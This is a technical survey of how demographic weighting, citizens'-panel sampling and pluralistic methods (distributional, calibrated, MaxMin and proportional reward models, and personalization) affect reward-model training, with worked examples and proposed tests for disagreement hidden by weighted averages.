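The simulation was also easier than a real project because the researchers knew each annotator's type. Developers know traits such as age, which may be only loosely related to the views that matter. Suppose 60% of type B people and 40% of type A people are over 40, both in the population and among the annotators. Type B is half the population but only a third of the annotators in the first unbalanced set. Weighting the annotators to match the population's age mix would raise type B's share only from 33.3% to 33.9%.

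The two types also probably differ more than most real groups do. The gap between them is twice the bias, so it can reach 60 points, compared with roughly 13 to 18 points implied by the DICES figures. With a 16-point gap, the first unbalanced set would be off by less than 3 points, so PAIR would have little to correct.

Copying adds no new people, so three type B annotators supply half of the labels for each tweet in the adjusted set, and the effective sample size per tweet is 8 instead of 12. The simulation also drew every type B label from the correct probability, so it didn't test what happens when a group's few annotators are atypical of it.

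### A citizens' panel drawn from PRISM

Sana and colleagues borrowed a method for choosing the members of citizens' assemblies. A computer finds panels of volunteers that meet a set of demographic quotas, then holds a lottery among those panels. Many different lotteries are possible under the quotas, and the LEXIMIN algorithm picks the one that maximizes the lowest chance of selection any volunteer has, then the next lowest, and so on.

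The quotas matched American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and each share could be off by up to a tenth of its value. Under these rules, PRISM's participants could fill a panel of at most 145 members.

The researchers used the lottery in two ways. For the "hard panel", they drew one panel of 145 people and trained only on the 5,737 pairs of answers that its members had judged. For the "soft" version, they kept all 1,394 annotators and their 57,750 pairs, and weighted each person by how likely the lottery was to select them. Neither version gave extra influence to annotators who had judged more pairs.

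The researchers trained versions of Llama with direct preference optimization. For comparison, they trained some versions on all the preference pairs without weights and others on pairs from 230 people in PRISM's American sample.

The test used 75 principles for AI behavior, based on rules that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle. It then ranked the models' answers to each question from best to worst, five times, with the answers in random order. The results for the version of Llama with eight billion parameters were:

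| Training data | Annotators | Pairs | Average passes over the pairs | Average number of rivals beaten (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft weights | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the soft-weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time (95% interval, 50.6% to 53.4%). The hard-panel model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time. The five models ranked in the same order with smaller versions of Llama, although the soft weights' advantage was smaller.

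The soft-weighted model won two points more than an even split, but demographic weighting may not be the reason. The unweighted model counted every pair equally, so annotators who labeled more pairs had more influence on it. A model that gave every annotator the same total weight, without using demographic information, would separate this effect from that of demographics, but Sana and colleagues did not report one. GPT-5.2 also chose the longer answer in 53.7% of comparisons. A preference of that size could explain the whole lead if the soft-weighted model gave the longer answer about three-quarters of the time.

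### Why the hard panel beat the soft weights

The hard panel's success is surprising because the soft weights have the same objective on average. Write L(i) for the average loss on annotator i's comparisons and q(i) for that person's chance of selection. The loss for one panel is:

hard loss = (1/145) × sum of L(i) over the 145 members

Each annotator appears in a share q(i) of the panels that the lottery could draw. Averaging the hard loss over all those panels therefore gives:

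soft loss = (1/145) × sum of q(i) × L(i) over all 1,394 annotators

The soft version also uses ten times as many pairs, so it should depend less on a few people's tastes. But the equality applies to the losses, and a model trained on the average loss can behave differently from a typical model trained on one panel.

One possible explanation is luck, since the researchers drew only one panel and another might have done better or worse. Their confidence intervals cover variation between questions and between GPT-5.2's rankings, but not between panels.

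Repetition could also explain the differences between the models. Every model received 3,538 training updates, enough for two passes over the full dataset. The hard panel's dataset is much smaller, so its model saw each pair about 20 times. The trained models rank in order of the number of passes, with the hard panel first and the American sample second.

Sana and colleagues partly tested this explanation. Training on the smaller datasets had changed the model's parameters more, so they retrained the hard-panel model with 2,200 updates, which changed its parameters about as much as the other models' had changed. It still ranked first, and its score fell only from 2.46 to 2.44. Even then, it had seen each pair about 12 times. Training on 145 randomly chosen annotators for the same number of updates would show how much of the gain comes from the quotas, but Sana and colleagues don't report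 that comparison.

The researchers suggest that the hard panel beat PRISM's American sample because LEXIMIN protects people in scarce groups and treats people with the same traits equally. This can't explain why the hard panel also beat the soft weights, which come from the same lottery.

It is also unclear whom the hard panel represents. Its 145 members matched American demographics, but only 56 were in the United States, while 27 were in Britain and the rest were elsewhere. Using the others as stand-ins for Americans assumes that a British graduate wants the same from a chatbot as an American graduate of the same age and religion. The panel nevertheless did better on the American principles than PRISM's American sample. Either the extra quotas mattered more than nationality, or the test was not very sensitive to specifically American preferences.

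The paper reports no results for any demographic group. Its appendices break the panel down by location and check the quotas, but all the scores are for the whole population. The principles came from a vote, so a model can follow them more closely without doing better for the people who voted against them.

### Experiments that compared groups

*Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024), a study of content moderation, did report results by group. The researchers asked people whether a moderator should treat two similar comments about different groups, such as men and women, the same way. They trained one classifier on all the labels and others on labels from a single group, such as women or Republicans. They then combined the group classifiers by vote, giving each group equal weight regardless of how many labels it had.

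They compared the two approaches for 24 combinations of gender, race, age and party. The vote was significantly more accurate for nine combinations and significantly less accurate for none. For non-White Republican women aged 38 or over, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, where 50% is chance, but this group had only five members.

Equal weights probably don't explain all the gains. If they did, the largest groups should have lost some influence and accuracy. Instead, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 59.8% for non-White Democratic men aged 38 or over, the largest combination (377 people). Voting itself may have helped, since a vote among several models often beats a single model, whatever data they learned from. Lerner and colleagues did not report a vote among models trained on random groups, which would have tested this.

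Training on a group's own labels did not reliably improve predictions of that group's labels. The classifier trained on men's labels predicted women's labels with 62.7% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for the one trained on women's labels. Annotators were labeling what they thought the average American would say, so men's and women's own opinions could differ more than these labels do.

A simulation in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows a limit of weighting each preference pair by the inverse of its group's size. The simulation used two artificial groups and 300 pairs. When one group was larger, the weights reduced the error for the worse-served group. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, every pair had the same weight, so the result was identical to unweighted training. A method that gave more weight to whichever group had the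 higher loss did better in both cases.

Unlike a standard reward model, the simulated model had information about which group each pair came from. But with either model, once demographic weights give each group its target share, they can't correct for a group whose preferences the model still fits poorly.

### Why weights can fade during training

All these methods work only if the weights affect the final model. In some neural networks, the weights have almost no effect by the end of training. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each. They gave one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes over the training data, the weights had no clear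 relationship to the classifications.

The effect of the weights faded because the network could classify every training image correctly, so it did not have to trade one error against another. Weights influence that trade-off by determining how much each error adds to the loss.

The logistic loss used for reward models shows how this happens. Let m be the amount by which the chosen answer outscores the rejected one. When m is large, the loss for that pair is approximately exp(−m). Giving the pair a weight of w then has the same effect as subtracting a constant from m:

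w × exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 10 has the same effect as reducing the score difference by 2.3 points. This matters a lot when the difference is 3 points, but very little when it is 100. Once a network has fitted every example, it can keep lowering the loss by making all its score differences larger, so the constant shift matters less and less.

Label noise doesn't necessarily preserve the effect of weighting. When Byrd and Lipton changed 5% of the labels to the wrong animal, the network memorized the errors and the effect of the weights still faded. A penalty on large parameters preserved some of it. Removing images of one animal, instead of giving them less weight, had a lasting effect.

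Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved part of this pattern in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. If a linear model can separate the training examples perfectly, weights change how quickly it approaches its final decision boundary, but not where that boundary is. If some examples conflict, so that no boundary fits them all, the weights permanently change the part of the solution that depends on those examples. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that weights can keep more of their effect if the loss falls more slowly than the logistic loss as score differences grow.

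Reweighting can still be useful if training stops early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network to recognize four handwritten digits, using 100 examples each of two digits and ten each of the other two. Without reweighting, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but took until step 183 to distinguish the two rare ones. With reweighting, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

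The proposed explanation uses a simplified model that learns strong patterns in the data before weak ones. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the patterns that distinguish the common classes are about √R times as strong, so the model learns them about √R times as fast. For R = 10, the last pattern takes about 3.2 times as long to learn as the first. Suitable weights reduce this ratio to about 1.13. The model eventually learns the same thing with or without the weights, which change only the order of learning.

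Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that early stopping also gives well-calibrated probabilities in a model with more parameters than examples, while training to the end does not. A reward gap represents a probability, so too many training passes could exaggerate the gaps whether or not the developer reweights the data.

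### How fading might affect reward models

Reward model training usually ends long before the point where the weights' effect faded in these experiments. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a test for reward models, describes one epoch as common practice, although several recent projects got strong results with two or more. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* also used a single epoch. *Command A* (2025) reports that reward models at the AI company Cohere memorized so much that performance collapsed in a second epoch over the same data. Cohere therefore trained for one epoch on about four million lower-quality examples, then moved on to about 350,000 higher-quality ones.

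During a single epoch, the model updates its scores on each pair before it can memorize the annotator's choice, so the annotator's weight changes how far that choice moves the scores. Demographic weights should therefore keep most of their effect in reward models trained for one or two epochs. This is an inference from other kinds of networks, since none of these studies measured how the effect of annotator weights on a reward model changes with the number of epochs. The closest evidence comes from Byrd and Lipton, who fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the most extreme weights, its classifications took more than 100 epochs to settle.

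If a developer trains for many epochs, the risk that the weights lose their effect depends partly on how many people judged each pair. With one label per pair, as in most of PRISM, no other label contradicts the annotator's choice. A large enough network could fit every choice, and the effect of the weights would then fade. If several people judged the same pair and disagreed, no reward gap could fit all their choices, so the weighted share of votes for each response would still determine the best gap, however long training lasted. MultiPref averages four annotators per pair and HelpSteer2 averages 3.5, so the weights should keep their effect longer in those datasets.

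The same reasoning may explain why copying records still worked in PAIR after five epochs, since each tweet had at least nine labels, which often conflicted. Fading is less likely to explain why DemPO's soft weights had so little effect, because that model trained for only two epochs. The hard panel excluded everyone else's choices from training instead of weighting them, so its composition would have kept its effect through all 20 epochs.

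Copying records also risks memorization when the weights are very unequal. In the raking example, the developer copied the records of older annotators without a degree 11 times, so each of their choices would appear 11 times in a single epoch. If other reward models memorize as readily as Cohere's did, the model could memorize those choices without learning to predict what similar people would prefer on new prompts.

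## Reward models and training rules that keep the spread of preferences

To keep an average from hiding disagreement, a developer has to represent the spread of preferences, which takes more than one score per answer. The developer also has to decide what a chatbot should do when people want different answers. More data helps represent the spread but doesn't settle that decision, because every rule favors some people over others.

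Both steps need labels that still contain the disagreement. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent projects reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label before training. In the ideal case, the reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote, so a 51% win counts as much as a 99% win.

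### A distribution of scores for each answer

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced alongside their Borda count theorem, trains on the same records as a standard reward model and needs no annotator IDs or group labels. The simpler version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and treats people's scores as normally distributed:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

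Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, used where the Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function. A second version, called categorical, does not assume a normal distribution and gives each of several evenly spaced scores its own probability. In both versions, the spread represents disagreement rather than lack of data, so it should not shrink to zero as the dataset grows.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's data, which mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explained, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean-and-variance version gave 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined figure shows that the model detected the conflict without information about which instructions each annotator had followed. The categorical version gave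 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the two versions give such different figures for the same data, the measure is more useful for comparing datasets than for stating how much disagreement one contains.

Representing the conflict did not by itself make the reward model safer. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, the standard model preferred the harmful answer in 25% of cases. Ranking answers by the average of their distributions raised this to 31% for the mean-and-variance version and 32% for the categorical one. The rate fell, to 20% and 13% respectively, only when the researchers ranked answers by the 1st percentile of their distributions. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons dropped by two points for the mean-and-variance version and stayed the same for the categorical one.

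Ranking answers by a low percentile of their scores is a choice about whose preferences to favor. With a normal distribution, the 1st-percentile score is μ − 2.33σ. An answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 gets −0.33, while a blander one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 gets 0.30. The blander answer ranks higher, although people like it less on average. This is a sensible way to avoid harmful answers, but if the spread came from differences in taste, a few people with strong dislikes could block an answer that most others want. The experiment doesn't show how the method handles groups of annotators, because the conflict it detected was between two sets of instructions.

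Choices also don't determine the size of the spread. If 62% of people prefer answer 1, the difference between the means has to be 0.31 times the combined standard deviation, √(σ₁² + σ₂²). A difference of 0.31 with a combined standard deviation of 1 fits the data, and so does a difference of 3.1 with a standard deviation of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Annotators never compare answers to different prompts, so the multiplier could even differ between prompts.

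Their remedy adds two labels to each answer, recording whether it clears a low threshold and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the low one and a 50% chance of clearing the high one, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the chance of clearing the low one is only 69%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

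Fang and colleagues compared this method with standard and distributional reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which contain several people's votes on each pair, and on PersonalLLM, whose preferences come from AI models. They report consistent gains on all four datasets, in tests of the reward models and in the chatbots trained with them. This is some of the best evidence from human votes that modeling the spread can help. However, the threshold labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so part of the gain may come from this extra supervision. The labels also don't record how much people's ratings of an answer varied. A developer could collect threshold labels from annotators instead.

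### Who holds which view

Suppose a chatbot answers two different prompts, and half of its users would score each answer at 10 while the rest would score it at 0. If the same half likes both answers, those users get 20 points in total and the others get none. If opposite halves like them, everyone gets 10. Each answer has the same distribution of scores either way, so distributional preference learning can't distinguish the two cases.

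Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. They consider it a problem for sequences of decisions, such as a robot's movements, but not for judging the risk of a single chatbot answer. However, people who use a chatbot every day get hundreds of answers, so it matters to them whether they are always in the half that loses.

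Pareto-optimal preference learning produces a set of complete reward functions, each meant to express one coherent view. It starts with random candidates and goes through the recorded choices in random order. It drops every candidate that gets the first choice wrong, then tests the remaining candidates on the second choice, and continues until one candidate is left or the choices run out. If all the remaining candidates get a choice wrong, it skips that choice. It repeats this process with new random orders so that different views can come first. It then makes small random changes to the winners and starts again.

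The input is the usual list of anonymous choices. On the same test with trick prompts, the average score across the set of functions was higher for the harmful answer in 17.6% of cases, and the 10th-percentile score was higher for it in 15.0%. Accuracy on helpfulness was about 66% with either score. To serve a particular group, a developer picks the function that best fits a small sample of that group's choices.

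The supporting theorem assumes that nobody makes mistakes. In real data, a careless click can come first in the random order and shape a reward function as much as a sincere choice can. Anonymous data also can't show which views come from the same person, so the method may combine one person's opinion on loans with another person's opinion on religion.

### Matching the share of people on every pair

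*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains several reward functions and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer that answer. The calibration error is the average squared difference between that weight and that share. The method needs several votes on each pair but no annotator IDs or groups.

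If 62% of people prefer answer 1 in a pair, reward functions with a total weight of 0.62 should score answer 1 higher, and the remaining 0.38 should favor answer 2. A standard reward model also records the 62%, as a modest gap between the two rewards, but it has only one set of scores, and the last stage of training can turn that gap into a chatbot that gives answer 1 about 99% of the time. With several reward functions, a developer can train a chatbot on each. The service can then show users more than one answer, let them choose the chatbot that suits them, or pick a chatbot at random in proportion to the weights. Random selection gives answer 1 about 62% of the time.

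The 62% still doesn't show who the other 38% are. They could come mostly from one age group or equally from all of them. Nor does it show whether the same people will be outvoted on the next pair. Suppose that 62% also prefer answer 1 on a second pair. Both of these sets of reward functions are perfectly calibrated:

| Preferred answers on the two pairs | Weights in set X | Weights in set Y |
|---|---|---|
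| Answer 1 on both | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Answer 1, then answer 2 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Answer 2, then answer 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Answer 2 on both | 0.38 | 0 |

A chatbot that always gives answer 1 disappoints 38% of people twice if set X is correct, and nobody twice if set Y is correct. To find out which is right, a developer needs to know which choices came from the same person. The paper acknowledges that many different populations produce the same shares and aims only to find one that fits them.

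The number of functions can be small. The reward functions of 25 randomly chosen people would give a typical error of at most 10 percentage points per pair, however large the population. Since nobody's full reward function is known, the researchers train one model on the vote shares and each later model on the remaining errors. They built sets of eight Llama 3 models, each with eight billion parameters, and tested them on MultiPref, PersonalLLM, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries. Sets of just two to four models were better calibrated than any single model that always picks one answer.

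That is a weak baseline, though. A model that always predicts the majority's choice is off by 38 points on the 62% pair, while a standard reward model that predicts 62% has no error there. The comparison shows that several fixed rankings describe a population better than one does, but not that they predict vote shares better than a Bradley–Terry model.

Vote shares are also noisy. If 62% of people would prefer one response, the share observed with four annotators per pair, as in MultiPref, is typically off by 24 points. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains AI judges to predict such shares, found that most existing datasets have too few ratings per pair for reliable estimates. It instead used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate ten labels per pair, so its targets describe variation in one AI model's labels rather than in people's.

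The calibration paper also has a rule for removing extreme reward functions, but it can remove one that represents a real minority. One version drops any function that disagrees with people more than five times as often as the best possible function does. If 10% of the population disagrees with the rest on every pair, the majority's function disagrees with people 10% of the time and the minority's 90% of the time. The rule would drop the minority's function even if the set of functions had matched every share exactly.

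### Raising the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start by proving that a single reward model can't fit groups that disagree. Their result puts a minimum on the distance between the shared reward model's parameters and those that would suit one group:

distance ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

In this formula, η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is a limit on the size of the features the reward model uses. A second bound, on how much worse the trained chatbot serves the group, is also proportional to ε(1 − η).

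Demographic weights change η. In the earlier example, 90% of group A and 20% of group B prefer answer 1, so ε is 0.7. With 60/40 weights, ε(1 − η) is 0.28 for A and 0.42 for B. With equal weights, it is 0.35 for each. The two figures always add up to 0.7, so reweighting shifts the guaranteed error between the groups without reducing the total.

MaxMin-RLHF fits several reward functions, one for each group of annotators. It needs annotator IDs and a chosen number of groups, but no demographic traits. It assigns each annotator to the reward function that best explains their choices, refits the functions, and repeats until the assignments settle. Then, at each step of training the chatbot, it finds the group with the lowest average score and updates the chatbot to raise that score.

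The largest experiment used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with conflicting tastes. When one group was ten times the size of the other, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices with 72% accuracy and the minority's with 42%. With groups of equal size, accuracy was 67% and 70%, so balancing the data greatly helped the minority. In one pair of groups, the chatbot trained with MaxMin beat the original model 57.5% and 60% of the time by the two groups' standards, compared with 56% and 52% for a chatbot trained with a single reward model on balanced data. The test used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points.

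The MaxMin rule ignores group size. Suppose 99% of people score answer 1 at 0.9 and answer 2 at 0.3, while the other 1% score them at 0.1 and 0.2. MaxMin picks answer 2 because its lowest group score is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for answer 1. This choice lowers the large group's score by 0.6 per person to raise the small group's by 0.1. If the small group's scores come from only a few annotators, noise alone could determine which answer MaxMin picks.

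Shirali and colleagues showed that, even with two large groups, the result can depend on where the developer sets the zero point of each group's scores, which comparisons can't determine. In the polarized example, A prefers answer 1 by 2.20 points and B prefers answer 2 by 1.39. If the developer sets answer 2 to 0 for both groups, answer 1 scores −1.39 for B, so the rule picks answer 2. If the developer sets answer 1 to 0 for both, answer 2 scores −2.20 for A, so the rule picks answer 1.

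Developers can also choose a compromise between optimizing for the worst-off group and optimizing for the average. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared the minimum, maximum and average of the groups' scores with an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. They used Pew surveys from many countries and treated each country as a group. The adaptive rule gave the most equal scores, and its answers matched each country competitively with the other rules. However, the scores came from models that predict each country's answers, and a chatbot that served every country equally badly would also get a perfect score on the measure of equality.

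### Giving each favorite its share

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should give each answer with a probability that reflects the share of people who like it best. They call this population-proportional alignment. It needs only the share of people who prefer each answer in each pair, with no IDs or group labels.

Those shares limit how many people can have a given answer as their favorite. People choose their favorite in every comparison, so the share of people who favor an answer can't exceed the lowest share it gets against any alternative. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to this limit. In the earlier example with three answers about the loan, 60% of people favor refusal and 40% favor the small loan. The lowest share is 60% for refusal, 40% for the small loan and 0% for the full loan. The chatbot would therefore refuse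 60% of the time and suggest the small loan 40% of the time, which matches people's favorites. A standard reward model would score the small loan highest.

The probabilities don't always exactly match the share of people who favor each answer. Suppose half of the population ranks refusal first, the small loan second and the full loan last, and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every comparison is then a 50/50 tie, as it would be if people's rankings were random. The method gives each answer a third of the probability, even though the small loan is nobody's favorite. With many possible answers, no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee a close match. Kim and colleagues prove that with 20 answers, no such method can guarantee every favorite more than a tenth of its proportional share in all populations.

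A proportional rule regularly gives answers that most people reject. If 5% of people rank an answer first and everyone else ranks it last, the chatbot will still give it some of the time. When 62% of users prefer answer 1 and 38% prefer answer 2, the rule gives 53% of users the answer they prefer on average (0.62² + 0.38²), compared with 62% if the chatbot always gives answer 1. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee each favorite some part of its share and always pick the answer that beats every other by majority vote when one exists.

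The method therefore includes a setting that moves gradually from proportional to majority choice. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, the proportional form's picks beat a randomly chosen movie 60% of the time, and every movie got at least 49% of its proportional share. At the majority end, the win rate rose to 78%, the same as for standard RLHF, but some people's favorites had no chance of being picked. The proportional form also gave people much less to gain from lying about their preferences. In tests with language models, the trade-off between win rate and proportionality was clear for made-up questions about favorite colors but much weaker for ordinary instructions, where GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences.

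A developer can also train a language model directly on the share of survey respondents who chose each answer. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on Americans' answers to Pew questions. On questions outside the training data, the average distance between the model's answer shares and the real ones fell from 0.22 to 0.13. A single adjustment to the original model's overall confidence, tuned on the survey data, reduced the distance to 0.17, so more than half of the improvement did not require changing the order in which the model ranked the options. A similar model, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, lost some of its ability to write creatively.

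### A different answer for each user

Personalization avoids the choice between groups by giving users different answers. In the polarized example, 86% of users get the answer they prefer if a chatbot answers according to each user's group, compared with 62% if everyone gets answer 1. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that personalization helps people with minority tastes without making the service worse for anyone else.

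Personalization methods take a user's own history, ratings or stated wishes and produce a reward function or a chatbot adapted to that person. They differ mainly in how much data they need from each user. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists several, including PAL, which learns personalized reward models, and FSPO, which adapts a model from a few examples of a user's preferences. Traits such as age and gender are a poor substitute for a user's own preference data, since they added almost nothing to predictions for new annotators in Orlikowski and colleagues' tests.

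Data on individual preferences doesn't guarantee good predictions either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can judge answers by an individual's preferences, found that the best current models struggle to do so.

Personalization also can't settle questions that need one shared rule. Two users can get different advice about a brother's loan, but a forum needs one policy on which comments to remove, and a chatbot shouldn't help build a weapon because one user wants it to. Gârbacea accepts that personalization could trap people in filter bubbles, fix their current values in place or make manipulation easier. Gârbacea proposes allowing personalization only within safety limits that apply to everyone, but someone still has to set those limits, and people disagree about them too.

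### Where demographic weights belong

If a developer multiplies the training loss by demographic weights, the groups' preferences merge before anyone sees them. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) makes a similar point about averaging in general. It argues that the training objective causes models to serve minorities poorly, and recommends keeping preferences separate during reward model training.

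The alternative is to estimate each group's preferences first and apply the population shares afterwards. In the polarized example, weighting the two groups' separate reward models by population shares of 60% and 40% gives the same 62% as a weighted loss, but anyone can still check the groups' own figures of 90% and 20%. If a new census puts the groups at 50% each, the developer can recalculate the total as 55% without retraining the reward models. The developer can also use the same two models to average the groups' scores, apply a worst-group rule or personalize the service.

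Whether this is possible depends on what the method knows about the annotators:

| Method | Information needed about annotators | Where demographic weights can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional and Pareto-optimal preference learning | None | Before fitting, in how much each choice counts |
| Pairwise calibration | None | Before fitting, in the vote shares |
| Population-proportional alignment | None | Before fitting, in the vote shares |
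| MaxMin-RLHF | Which choices came from the same person | Nowhere in the worst-group rule |
| Separate reward model for each group | Each annotator's group | After fitting |
| Separate reward function for each person | Which choices came from the same person | After fitting, if traits are also known |

Methods that work with anonymous choices are easier to use on existing datasets, but the developer can't apply the weights after training. For instance, a pairwise calibrated set may contain a reward function with a weight of 0.38, but it doesn't show how many older people hold the view that function represents. If the annotator pool was too young, the developer has to correct the vote shares before training. With four votes per pair, a single older annotator could then supply most of a pair's weight.

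Separate models for demographic groups miss most disagreement, because it occurs among people who share the same recorded traits. Estimating preferences for each person avoids this but leaves little data for each estimate. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) addresses the shortage by fitting a few reward functions that all annotators share and describing each person as a mixture of them. With five shared functions, four numbers describe a person's preferences, since the mixture has to add up to 100%. A developer could also pull the estimates for people with few choices toward the average, as Raj did with rating scales in PRISM. The system then treats the annotators as potential jurors, and demographic weights or quotas can make the jury match the population without changing anyone's estimated preferences.

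*Projection Optimization* (2025) gives each group its own objective and a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and trains one model to keep the weighted total of the groups' shortfalls on those objectives small. The weights could be census shares, but they could also be equal or favor a disadvantaged group, so population shares don't determine which rule to use.

Applying the weights later also doesn't fix a bad sample. Jo describes an earlier system that combines language models trained to reflect the views of different communities and weights them by population share, such as the proportions of Democrats and Republicans in the United States. This assumes that each model represents its community well, just as survey weighting assumes that the respondents in each cell represent everyone in that cell. Jo calls the assumption about the models strong and difficult to test.

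## How to test whether weighting has hidden disagreement

A developer who has kept each annotator's traits with their choices can check whether a weighted total hides disagreement between groups. The simplest check uses only percentages, and the most demanding requires a trained reward model and annotators whose choices were not used to train it.

### Group shares beside the weighted total

For each pair of answers that enough people judged, the developer calculates the share of each group that prefers answer 1 and lists it beside the weighted total. In the polarized example, this means reporting 90% for group A and 20% for group B next to the combined 62%. A group's own votes are part of the total, so its distance from the total understates its distance from other people:

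difference from the total = (1 − group's share of the weight) × difference from everyone else

Group A has 60% of the weight and is 28 points above the total, but 70 points above everyone else.

Each share needs a confidence interval, which the developer should calculate by resampling annotators rather than comparisons. Suppose 20 people make 50 comparisons each. If all 1,000 choices were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 points. If each person always chooses the same kind of answer, the data contains only 20 independent opinions, and the margin is about 22 points. Raj resampled PRISM participants 4,000 times, keeping each person's ratings together. If people within a group have unequal weights, the margin depends on the group's effective sample size.

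Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, published group results next to an overall result weighted to match the British and American censuses. They had 23,404 people compare 28 AI models in conversation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Among Americans aged 18 to 34, Mistral's Magistral Medium came first, but it fell to fifth among those aged 55 and over. Between the same age groups in Britain, it fell from second to tenth. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

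Ranks exaggerate some of these differences, because many lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores and a small change in score could move them several places. The statistical model also added separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics, so it could not detect a preference specific to, say, young Republicans.

Averages over many items can also miss clear disagreements about individual items. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) analyzed EPIC, a dataset in which men and women judged whether short texts were ironic. Men said yes 32.3% of the time and women 30.4%, but the majority answer among men differed from the majority answer among women on 26% of the texts.

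### Pairs whose preferred answer changes

The developer can find the preferred answer in each pair from the unweighted data, from the weighted data and from each group's data alone, then count the pairs where it changes. Changes between the unweighted and weighted data show how much the mix of annotators mattered. Changes between the weighted data and one group's data show where that group's preference is lost in the weighted total. Groups can still disagree on many pairs even when weighting changes very few preferred answers.

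Some reversals are due to chance. If 60% of both men and women prefer answer 1, the majorities among three randomly chosen men and three randomly chosen women will differ 46% of the time. With 25 of each, they will differ 26% of the time. To estimate how many reversals to expect by chance, the developer can shuffle the group labels among the annotators and count again. If few people judged each pair, the developer has to train a reward model on each group instead and compare how much the models differ with how much models trained on random groups of the same size differ.

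In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured reversals with a single rate: how often two different groups, drawn at random in proportion to their share of the data, preferred different models in a pair. In votes from LM Arena, the rate was 42% to 47% for the five most divided pairs. The data identified groups only by the language of the prompt, and people writing in Polish asked different questions from people writing in English. A reversal could therefore mean that one model writes worse Polish, rather than that Polish speakers have different tastes.

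A count of reversals does not distinguish a 51–49 split from a 90–10 split. It also misses groups that favor the same answer to different degrees, such as 90% and 55%, so the developer should also record the size of the gaps between groups.

### Whether groups differ by more than chance

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, developed a test that uses all the items at once. For each group, it compares two kinds of agreement, both corrected for chance in the same way as Krippendorff's alpha:

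group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

An index above 1 means that a group's members agree with one another more than with outsiders. If the index is below 1, they agree more with outsiders, so the group may contain factions that the label doesn't describe.

The researchers tested whether an index could be due to chance by shuffling the demographic profiles among the annotators many times, keeping each annotator's answers intact, and recalculating the index each time. The result is significant if few of the shuffled groups have an index as extreme as the real one. This method doesn't assume that ratings are independent, which matters because each annotator supplies many of them.

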